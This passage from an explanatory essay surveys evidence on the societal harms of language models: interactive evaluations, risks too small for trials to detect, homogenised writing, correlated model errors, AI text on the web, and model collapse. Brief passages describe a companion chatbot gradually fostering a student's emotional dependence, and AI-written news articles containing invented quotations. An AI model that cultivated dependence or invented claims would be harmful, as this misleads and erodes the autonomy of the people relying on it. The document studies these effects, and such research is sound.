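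### Tests that include the user

Evaluators could include some of the context in their tests. Ibrahim and colleagues propose doing this for "interaction harms", which develop as a person uses a model repeatedly. Most safety tests are static and examine single responses to prepared prompts. An interactive evaluation follows a conversation over many turns, and perhaps many sessions, to see how the model and the user affect each other.

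One example is a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but the companion gradually changes how the student makes decisions and becomes emotionally important to them. Longer tests can reveal behavior that is absent at first. In one study, models sometimes began to express humanlike desires only after a few turns.

The cheapest way for evaluators to supply the user's side of a conversation is to have another AI model play the user. This also lets them test situations that would be unethical to test on people. But a simulated user cannot become lonely or dependent, so the evidence still consists of outputs. The value of that evidence depends on how closely the simulation resembles a person.

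Studies with human participants, such as persuasion experiments, can measure changes in what people believe, feel and do. They cost more, and people may behave differently in a laboratory. Records of real conversations avoid that problem. In one project, researchers analysed millions of conversations with ChatGPT and surveyed users over time about their emotional well-being. But such records are private, often belong to companies, and exist only once people have started using the product. It is also hard to tell from them whether the chatbot caused a change.

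Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining these methods. Once an experiment shows how a pattern in a model's replies affects people, evaluators can look for that pattern with a cheaper static test. For example, if an experiment showed that constant flattery makes people more dependent on a chatbot, counting flattering replies would provide evidence about harm, at least for people like those in the experiment. This is probably the best answer to the argument from context, because it uses evidence about people to interpret test results that could not show harm on their own.

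Evaluators seem to need to know more about a user than the user would tell the chatbot, so writing more realistic prompts, in which users mention their circumstances, may not be enough. Kempermann and colleagues tested such prompts in a second study by adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. In one version they started with the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and in another with those that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither version fully closed the gap between the ratings with and without a profile.

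How much of the context a test can cover depends on the product. A bank that runs a chatbot for questions about accounts can list most of the requests and kinds of customer, and test the chatbot with both. The argument from context is much weaker there, because few settings remain untested. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose chatbot, and a test of a hundred settings shows little about a setting that the testers didn't think of.

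Interactive tests also focus on the person using the model, who is often not the person harmed. Ibrahim and colleagues recognise this by classifying harm to the user separately from harm to others, whether intended or not. In one of their examples, a user trusts a model's biased judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. An experiment with managers could measure how often they follow the model's advice, but not what happens to the applicants they reject.

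An evaluator could simulate thousands of conversations in which a fraudster asks a chatbot for a deadline reminder to use as a phishing email, without learning whether an employee who receives it would give away a password. That depends on the employee's mail filter, how busy they are that morning and whether they really have a deadline, none of which appears in the fraudster's conversation with the chatbot.

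## How small effects add up across many users and many models

Some harms appear only when many people use AI, so an evaluator would miss them even after following one chatbot user everywhere and learning all of that user's circumstances. Weidinger and colleagues place these harms in the systemic layer of their framework. They note that an effect too small to detect in single interactions can be obvious across a society.

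Small effects can add up in four ways. Tiny risks can accumulate over a large population. People who use the same tools can become more alike. A burden can pass a threshold, such as the number of letters an office can read. And people and institutions can adapt to AI in ways that make the original effect larger or smaller. The four often occur together, but an evaluator needs different evidence for each.

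### A risk too small for a trial to find

Suppose using a chatbot raises a person's yearly risk of some harm, such as losing savings in a bad investment, from 1.00 per cent to 1.01 per cent. Few people would stop using it for that reason. But more than a billion people use language models, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). Among a billion users, that increase would cause 100,000 extra cases a year.

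The usual way to find out whether something causes harm is a randomised trial, in which one group (or "arm") uses the chatbot and the other does not. Researchers conventionally accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call the trial's power. When the two risks are close, the number of people they need in each arm is roughly

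n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the ordinary risk, 0.01, and d is the increase, 0.0001. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The trial would need about 15.5 million people per arm, or 31 million in all, for a year. With only 10,000 people per arm, the expected number of cases would be 100 in one arm and 101 in the other, and chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 14.

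The size of the trial depends on how the harm is spread across users as well as on its total. If all 100,000 extra cases fell on the most vulnerable 1 per cent of users, and their ordinary risk was also 1 per cent, their risk would double to 2 per cent. A trial restricted to those users would need only about 2,300 people per arm (this calculation uses a separate variance for each arm because the gap is so wide). But the researchers would have to know in advance which users were vulnerable.

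National statistics cover enough people to reveal a small rise in harm, but it is hard to tell what caused the rise. If a billion people each had a 1 per cent annual risk, there would be about 10 million cases a year. Chance would move that total by only a few thousand, so an extra 100,000 cases would stand out. But a recession, or a change in how banks record losses, could easily move the total by as much. If nearly everyone starts using chatbots at about the same time, there is also no unexposed group to compare them with.

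In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that language models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and tested whether the crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts by more than the true outcomes would explain. The estimated influence was positive but not distinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of that size, so the result is weak evidence that there was none. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but the paper's figures imply that about 1,300 would be needed for the conventional 80 per cent chance of detection. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models, and probably less inclined than most people to copy them.

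Each of the 100,000 extra cases happens to a particular person, but the evidence for them exists only in the aggregate, because nobody can tell these people apart from the 10 million who would have been harmed anyway. A loss of variety is different because the harm itself exists only across many people or texts.

### Better stories that are more alike

The first clear case came from an experiment on short fiction. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group worked alone, another could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the last could ask for up to five. Writers could not copy and paste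 the ideas. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing at first that some writers could use AI.

The raters preferred the assisted stories. Access to one idea raised the average novelty score by 5.4 per cent, and access to five raised it by 8.1 per cent. Usefulness scores, which roughly measured whether the story suited its audience and could become a publishable book, rose by 3.7 and 9.0 per cent. Writers who had scored poorly on an earlier creativity test gained the most.

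Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by converting each story into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They then compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher in the group with one AI idea than in the group without AI, and 0.72 points higher in the group with five. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so either increase was about a tenth of that range. The assisted stories were also about 5 per cent closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that the writers stayed near their starting point.

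Someone who read the stories one at a time would correctly conclude that AI had improved them. The loss of variety is a property of the whole set. *The convergence paradox* emphasizes this distinction between individual stories and the set because people tend to wrongly infer "the writers became less creative" from "the stories became more alike".

The result depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) measured the 293 stories again with three other embedding programs and found the same effect with all three. But the effect reversed when they applied a common correction, which subtracts the average of all the stories from each one and stretches what is left to a standard length. The AI-assisted stories were close to the average, so the stretching magnified the little that was left of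 them into an apparent difference. A measure without the stretching gave the original result, so the finding looks sound for short stories written with help from one model.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. A study by Liu suggested that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while liberals' comments did not. Liu and Shu later replaced every comment with a random one of similar length and still found 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups. The measure rated longer comments as more alike regardless of content, and conservatives' comments had been getting shorter but stopped doing so in 2022. The effect disappeared once Liu and Shu allowed for length.

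In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. After ChatGPT came out, the code became more alike in its wording, such as variable names, but the methods contestants used to solve the problems did not clearly converge.

The most striking change was in the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's results repeatable. Programmers have long liked to use 42, a reference to a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT was released to 91.9 per cent by May 2026. Burtch suggests that contestants tell an AI assistant which method they want but let it choose the seed. If so, people's work becomes more alike in the choices they leave to AI, and their methods could converge too if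 they stopped choosing those themselves. Kaggle contestants have an unusually good reason to keep choosing their own methods, because the contests reward a solution that beats everyone else's.

### Similar answers from different models

Different models give similar answers, so spreading users across them may do little to preserve variety. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven language models from seven companies. One test asks for unusual uses for an object such as a fork or a hammer. Scored individually, the models were about as original as the people. But the average distance between two models' lists of uses was only 0.46, compared with 0.74 between two people's lists, on a scale where 0 means identical in content. Telling the models to be bold and original raised their average to 0.58. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly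 reports that better prompts made single ideas more novel, but models from different providers still produced similar ideas.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study but harder to interpret. It put 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to more than 70 models. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent, whereas answers paired at random from the whole collection scored 10 to 20 per cent. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

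Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy to pass. Answers to unrelated requests share no topic, so any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. They instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains.

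Jiang and colleagues also did not compare the models with people, who have long described time as a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett's study is therefore better evidence on whether models are more alike than people are, even though its tests were simple.

Different models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google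 and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

However, random choice may be the wrong baseline for judging how often models agree. Two students who have never met can make the same mistake because the question is hard. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for the difficulty of each question in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

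That does not settle the matter, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. A shared weakness is hardest to measure when all the available models have it, since the questions they get wrong because of it will look hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models by themselves, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated, and the similarity became visible only after they added models from other companies.

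### Thresholds and feedback

Shared mistakes matter most when a person needs only one success. An applicant rejected by one firm can try the next, so the serious harm comes when every firm rejects them. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which up to 20 firms rank the same applicants for the same kind of job and each interviews its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75 per cent would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter of applicants. Some of the excluded applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

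Firms could in principle use different models instead of sharing one, without making worse decisions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks allow multiple equally accurate models that disagree about particular people.

Thresholds also mean that an evaluator cannot estimate total harm by multiplying the effect of one use by the number of uses. Suppose the clerks at the town council that receives 20,000 chatbot-written objections can read only 500 letters before the decision. When 50 have arrived, one more only takes up a minute of a clerk's time. Multiplying that minute by 20,000 would badly underestimate the damage, because after the 500th letter each new one may keep the clerks from reading a letter from a neighbour. An evaluator cannot foresee this from the chatbot's output alone, because it depends on how many letters will come and how many the clerks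 can read.

People and institutions also react, which can reverse a result. The interview simulation alone suggested that a shared model was bad for applicants, but each firm in it stopped after choosing its top quarter. In reality, a firm whose first choice goes elsewhere makes an offer to someone else. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job to fill. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured few had several offers to choose from. The firms, however, were less likely to hire the people whom human raters had judged best.

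An effect can also grow as people react to it. Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma. A writer whose AI-assisted stories get better ratings has a reason to use AI again, and if other writers do the same, stories become even less varied, though no writer wanted that. Developers may then train new models on the more uniform writing. The experiment did not follow writers over time, so these later effects are predictions.

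A larger sample can't solve the problem that feedback creates for trials. If publishers come to expect the polish of AI-assisted stories, writers who have never used AI will also feel pressure to match it. A comparison of users with non-users would then miss any change that both groups share.

### What a comparison of many models can reveal

Evaluators usually test one model at a time, but several of the studies above found an aggregate effect by comparing many outputs. Wenger and Kenett needed only the lists that models and people had written. Kim and colleagues used answers already collected by leaderboards, which publish models' benchmark scores. Every model on a leaderboard answers the same questions, so the operators could routinely report which models get the same questions wrong, as Kim and colleagues encourage them to do. Before releasing a new model, a developer could also check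 whether it repeats the mistakes of models already in use.

Comparing the outputs of several models can therefore reveal some of the supposedly non-testable harms that tests of a single model miss. This is an exception to the claim that output-based tests can't capture societal harms, though it covers only one of the four mechanisms well. Comparing outputs can show that models are similar, but it would not reveal a risk that every model raises by 0.01 percentage points, since the answers might all look equally harmless. It also would not show how many letters a council can handle or how publishers will react.

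Even for similarity, the comparison shows a hazard but not yet a harm. Burtch points out that similar suggestions from models need not lead to similar finished work, because people reject and rewrite the suggestions. He also thinks that audits of AI assistants are too narrow. They usually check whether a recommendation is correct and secure for the person who receives it, and he would also have them examine what happens if a great many people accept it. A flawed but popular software component might pass the usual check in each project and still cause thousands of programs to fail at once.

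### Why nobody can attribute the harm to one model

When models are similar, it is harder to say which of them caused a harm. If ten interchangeable chatbots with 100 million users each together caused the 100,000 extra cases a year, dividing the cases by users would attribute 10,000 to each chatbot. But if one of the chatbots had never existed, its users would have chosen one of the other nine and all 100,000 cases would still have happened, so measured by the difference it made, that chatbot caused none of them.

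The same is true of each of the other nine. The ten contributions add up to zero, although there would be 100,000 fewer cases in a world without chatbots. If one in ten of a chatbot's users would have given up on chatbots instead of switching, the difference it made would be 1,000 cases. So the answer for a single product could be 10,000, 1,000 or zero, depending on what the question means and what its users would otherwise have done. None of this can be read off from the product's outputs. (Investigators of fraud can face the same difficulty even when they know which program produced a fake voice.)

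Chatbots are nearly interchangeable for some purposes. In Wenger and Kenett's test of unusual uses, the average distance was 0.441 between models from Meta's Llama family and 0.445 between unrelated models. Harm is easier to attribute to a product that allows something its rivals block. For example, a voice cloner that doesn't require proof of consent may be the only one a fraudster can use, in which case withdrawing it could prevent losses.

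Substitution also affects experiments. If a developer withheld its chatbot from a random half of the people who wanted it, many in that half would use a rival's instead, and the trial would compare one chatbot with another. Finding no difference would show that the product was no worse than its competitors, but all of them could still be harmful. To measure the effect of chatbots in general, researchers would have to keep the control group off all chatbots for a year, and to detect a risk as small as the one above, that group would need 15.5 million people.

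## Pollution of the information ecosystem

Hutiri and colleagues use "pollution of the information ecosystem" to mean false or inaccurate material in public information. Researchers can look for this material on the web.

People also use the word "pollution" for at least four other changes, which online advice about pruning tomatoes can illustrate. Suppose there are 100 web pages on the subject and chatbots add 900 more, all of them accurate. The first change is the tenfold growth in volume. The second is sameness, if the new pages all recommend one method and readers rarely come across any other. The third is a decline in what people contribute to the public record, if gardeners who used to answer each other on a forum start asking a chatbot instead. The fourth is that readers may need longer to work out which writers have ever grown a tomato. In this example, only a page with false advice,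 such as watering the plants with bleach, would be pollution in Hutiri and colleagues' sense.

The other changes may be harmful too, but evidence that one has occurred doesn't show that the others have. Most of the figures people quote are for volume, which a program can estimate from the text alone, but somebody has to look up the facts to find out whether a page is accurate.

### How much of the web AI has written

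*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate of AI text on the web. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that regularly copies a large part of the public web, using 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

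The researchers sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. The most central tier has about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and 11.6 per cent of its pages contained AI text. In the least central tier, which holds 90 per cent of all sites, 27.5 per cent of pages did. The two least central tiers, whose sampled sites included a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor, accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

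AI text was also more common on English-only pages (32.8 per cent) than on pages with no English (17.0 per cent), and more common on .com sites (29.5 per cent) than on .edu and .gov sites (about 6 per cent each). These gaps remained when the researchers compared pages of similar length and centrality.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* for the Pew Research Center, found significant signs of AI writing in a much lower share of pages, 10 per cent. They ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot. Their figure is lower partly because Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which leaves out login pages and menus. Without that rule, Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19 per cent of English-language pages. They say this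 range brackets Pew's figure, but 10 per cent is below it. The rest of the gap may come from detector settings. Pew's detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, so Pew's was probably stricter.

Both of these figures include old pages, many of which were written before a chatbot could have produced them. The share is higher among new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, AI had written or helped to write roughly 35 per cent of the new websites. Pew Research Center also found 35 per cent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but cautions that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date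 and that these are not a random subset.

Newspapers have less AI text than new websites do. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1 per cent as wholly or partly AI-generated. As on the web, the most prominent publications had the least, with 1.7 per cent flagged at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. The language pattern was the reverse of the web's, with 8 per cent of English articles flagged and 31 per cent of those in other languages. Most of the flagged non-English articles were in Spanish, and Russell and colleagues suspect that local bilingual papers rely more on automation.

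### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

All these figures depend on detectors, which are programs that estimate from a text's wording whether AI wrote it. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI pages it flags, and its specificity is the share of human pages it does not flag.

If p is the true share of AI pages, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then the share of pages that the detector flags is

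f = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The first part is the AI pages it catches and the second is the human pages it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 28 per cent of pages as AI-written, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is (0.28 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.23 / 0.85, which is about 27 per cent. Out of 1,000 pages, AI wrote about 271, and the detector catches 244 of them. It also wrongly flags 36 of the 729 human pages, for a total of 280. The 36 false flags nearly offset the 27 AI pages it misses, so the correction changes little.

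Detection errors don't always cancel out. On pages that combine English with another language, the main detector in Visokay and colleagues' study flagged 28.5 per cent of pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. A flag rate of 28 per cent on such pages would therefore be consistent with no AI text.

Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. In a benchmark of non-English text, the same detector caught only 36 per cent of the AI-written text. If it flagged 7 per cent of non-English pages overall and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the human-written ones, the true AI share would be about 17 per cent. With a sensitivity of 71 per cent, which a newer commercial detector achieved on the same benchmark, the true share would be less than 9 per cent. The estimate for non-English pages is therefore much less certain than the one for English. In the researchers' own alternative calculations,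 it ranged from about 13 to 18 per cent, even without the two least realistic versions.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the correction. They estimated the false-positive rate from 30 snapshots taken before 2022, treating almost every flag in them as a mistake. To check this assumption, they ran the newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged only two. They let the error rates differ by language and kind of site, and weighted the results to match the whole archive. They also let the error rates change once after 2021, because AI writing and the web have changed since then.

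The estimate depends heavily on that last assumption. If flags become more common after 2021, either there is more AI text or the detector is making more mistakes about human text, and the flags alone can't show which. When the researchers allowed no change in the error rates, their estimate for August 2026 rose to 27.7 per cent, though that version fitted the data much worse. When a small pilot let the false-positive rate drift freely, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 per cent. The published margin of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent holds only if the error rates changed once and then stayed constant.

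The researchers ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English. In benchmark tests, Binoculars had caught 34 to 73 per cent of text that AI had written or helped to write, but it flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the recent web pages that the main detector had flagged. In their calculation, the researchers attribute this low overlap to Binoculars missing most AI text on real pages. They may be right, but the estimate then rests almost entirely on the main detector.

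Pangram, a private company, makes that detector, and the other three studies also used Pangram's products. The rough agreement among the four studies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a flaw in Pangram's method could affect them all. Russell and colleagues, whose team includes people from Pangram, compared Pangram's detector with a rival, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98 per cent of the articles that Pangram labelled human-written and 78 per cent of those it labelled AI-generated. The growth in AI text is probably real, but the exact percentages could be substantially wrong.

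### Pages, readers and errors

Even a perfect count of AI pages would not show how much AI text people read, because a page nobody has opened counts as much as a page with a million visitors. Visokay and colleagues point out that the most central tier held 4.2 per cent of pages over the whole period but 30.2 per cent of the link weight, which is the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. Real people don't click at random but use search engines, apps and social media, and much of what they see there is missing from Common Crawl, which cannot collect pages that require a login. Still, AI text is rarest on the sites that random clicking would reach most often, so its share of reading on the open web is probably below 24 per cent.

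The share of AI text also doesn't measure how much of the web is false. The French roofer may have asked a chatbot to tidy up an accurate description of the business, and many pages written by people are wrong. Finding out whether AI text makes the web less accurate requires checking what the pages claim, which only two of the four studies did.

| Study | Sample | Share with AI text | Accuracy | Variety |
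|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages of all ages, August 2026 | About 24% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages of all ages, July 2026 | 10% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | About 35% | No significant loss | Content more alike; no significant change in style |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% | Invented or false claims in 41% of AI articles and 5% of human ones | Not tested |

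Bestvater and colleagues counted some stylistic features common in AI text. Em dashes appeared about twice as often as in a snapshot from 2023, and a set of words that models favour, such as "delve" and "testament", appeared more than twice as often. This is further evidence that AI text has spread, but these counts don't measure whether the text is true.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether AI text was making the web less accurate. A language model picked out up to five factual claims from each website, and 50 people then tried to verify them. Months with more AI text did not have a higher share of false claims. The correlation was slightly negative but not statistically significant.

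This is weak evidence that accuracy has held up, because the test was so small. Each checker looked at claims from five websites, so the study covered at most 1,250 claims, or about 38 a month. If 5 per cent of human claims and 10 per cent of AI claims were false, the overall error rate would have risen by less than two percentage points as AI's share of new websites grew from nothing to 35 per cent. Chance alone would typically have moved each month's figure by about 3.5 points. On those assumptions, the study had roughly a one in eight chance of detecting that AI was wrong twice as often as people. The study's name for the hypothesis, "truth decay", also suggests a much larger change than a rise of less than two points.

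Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that the detector labeled AI-generated and 100 that it labeled human-written. They found at least one hallucination, meaning a fluent claim that is false or that the source material doesn't support, in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and events with the wrong date. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, but some of it could be due to the newspapers. The papers that use AI most are small and may have nobody to check stories, whether a person or AI writes them.

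The effect on newspapers as a whole is smaller than the gap in error rates between AI and human articles, because the detector classified only 5.2 per cent of the articles as fully AI-generated. If 41 per cent of those articles and 5 per cent of the rest contained an error, the overall share would be 0.052 × 41 + 0.948 × 5, or about 6.9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if people had written everything. This assumes that partly AI-generated articles are as accurate as human ones. A reader would hardly notice the change, but across 186,507 articles it would mean about 3,500 more with an error.

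Before release, a developer can roughly estimate e(AI) by counting how often its model invents a quotation, but it cannot measure p or know how many editors will check the quotations.

Dolezal and colleagues found that websites became more alike in content as AI text spread, but their writing style did not change significantly. Within the same months, AI websites were 33 per cent more similar to each other in content than human ones were. But the similarity scores were 0.070 for AI websites and 0.053 for human ones, on a scale where identical texts score 1, so both kinds were still extremely varied. Liu and Shu found on Reddit that measures of this type can reflect a text's length as well as its content. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) suggests that content may instead become more varied when a model rewrites existing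 news articles.

### Fewer public answers and more to check

The clearest evidence that AI can reduce what people contribute in public comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Anyone can read these answers, so one may help thousands of later visitors, while a chatbot's answer helps only the person who asked, unless that person publishes it.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Some were in Russian or Chinese, for users who had limited access to ChatGPT, and others were about mathematics, which ChatGPT then did poorly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the other sites. The comparison is useful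 because Stack Overflow was already in decline, so a before-and-after count would have overstated ChatGPT's effect.

Readers' votes on the remaining posts changed little, which suggests that the posts that disappeared were not mostly trivial or repeated questions. The number of new questions has continued to fall since then.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a drop in activity on Stack Overflow, but none in programming communities on Reddit. They suggest that people use Reddit partly for social contact. If so, the sites most at risk are those that people visit only to get an answer.

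Chatbots can also reduce the number of questions people ask and answer in public. This harm differs from pollution because it can happen without any false statements, and evaluating a model's outputs doesn't detect it. The better a chatbot answers programming questions, the less reason people have to ask them in public, so a high score on a coding benchmark could be an early sign of the harm.

A few days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with it, saying that they were often wrong but looked plausible and took almost no effort to produce. Volunteers needed expertise and time to check each answer. Even if they had caught every error before it misled a reader, they would have had less time for other work.

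Data on this harm are scarce. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo et al., 2025) describes how researchers could find out whether fabricated research papers are making the academic literature less reliable. They would first need to know how many unreliable papers journals rejected or retracted before generative AI existed. Databases record retractions, but only editors and reviewers know about the rejections. Researchers would then need to track both numbers over time and reliably identify AI-written papers. A rise in rejections might mean that journals are receiving more unreliable papers, and a rise in retractions might mean that they are publishing more of them.

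### Training models on the output of models

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web, so AI-generated text may end up in the training data of later models. Some researchers fear model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the output of the last and gets worse.

When each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, more and more rare material disappears, because samples tend to miss rare things. If one text in 1,000 mentions a particular local custom, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A model trained only on that sample would never write about the custom, and a second model trained only on the first model's output could not learn about it.

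In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in the training mix at every generation, the model got only slightly worse.

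Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that severe model collapse depends on discarding the old data. They compared what happens when each generation's new data replaces the earlier data and when it is added to it. In a simple statistical model that can be solved exactly, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate, the error is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, with one term per generation. This sum is about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total data. Experiments with small models of text, images and molecules gave similar results.

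New AI-generated pages add to the web's human writing more than they replace it, and developers can still train on archives from before 2022. These conditions reduce the risk of model collapse but do not remove it. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed mathematically that even a small fixed proportion of synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. That is much milder than a model's output degrading into nonsense, though researchers call both "model collapse". In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of the term and argued that the most alarming predictions rely on unrealistic conditions.

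Dolezal and colleagues write that their figure of 35 per cent turns model collapse from a theoretical risk into "an empirical concern". But they did not train any models, so they show only that the training data for new models is likely to contain a lot of AI text. They expect the effect to be confined to the first stage of training, since later stages mostly use data made for the purpose. They also say nobody yet knows whether the damage occurs when the text comes from many different models instead of earlier versions of the same model. So far, models have kept improving as AI text has spread. This counts against any prediction of rapid collapse, but it doesn't prove that unfiltered web text is harmless, because developers filter their data.

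Archives from before 2022 cannot cover newer subjects. If a programming language comes out next year and its users ask their questions only in private, a later model could learn about it from the official manual, a company's private records of chatbot conversations, or web pages that an earlier model wrote. The loss of public answers may therefore be a bigger problem for future models than model collapse, in which models degrade after training on the output of earlier models.

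### Whether more supply means more harm

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Their main argument is that demand, in the form of people's attention, limits the spread of misinformation, so making more of it should have little effect. False content was already cheap to produce, and there was far more of it online than anyone could read. Most people see little of it because they get their news from mainstream sources. A small minority sees a lot, mainly because they go looking for it, and they had no trouble finding it before generative AI.

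They give similar answers to the fears that AI could make misinformation more convincing and that it could tailor messages to individuals. Crude fakes and genuine photographs with false captions already work well enough for people who want to believe them, and reliable publishers can also use AI to improve their work. There is little evidence that tailoring a message makes much difference, and the sender still has to get it to its target.

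The web studies partly support this argument. AI text has grown fastest on the sites that attract the fewest links, as one would expect if much of it went unread. If so, doubling the number of AI pages could add very little to what people see.

One reply is that easier production still helps propagandists. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked website that started using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This shows that AI can increase the supply of propaganda without making it less persuasive, but not that more people read it, which is what Simon and colleagues doubt.

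A better reply is that their argument covers only falsehoods that people seek out or that somebody has to push. Readers of a local newspaper, for example, don't want made-up quotations. When 41 of 100 AI-written articles contain an invented or false claim, the errors reach people who wanted accurate news and had good reason to expect it. Their demand for reliable information does not protect them, because it led them to the articles in the first place. These errors fit the definition of pollution rather well, though they may be less damaging than deliberate propaganda, since many are trivial and they don't all push readers in the same direction.

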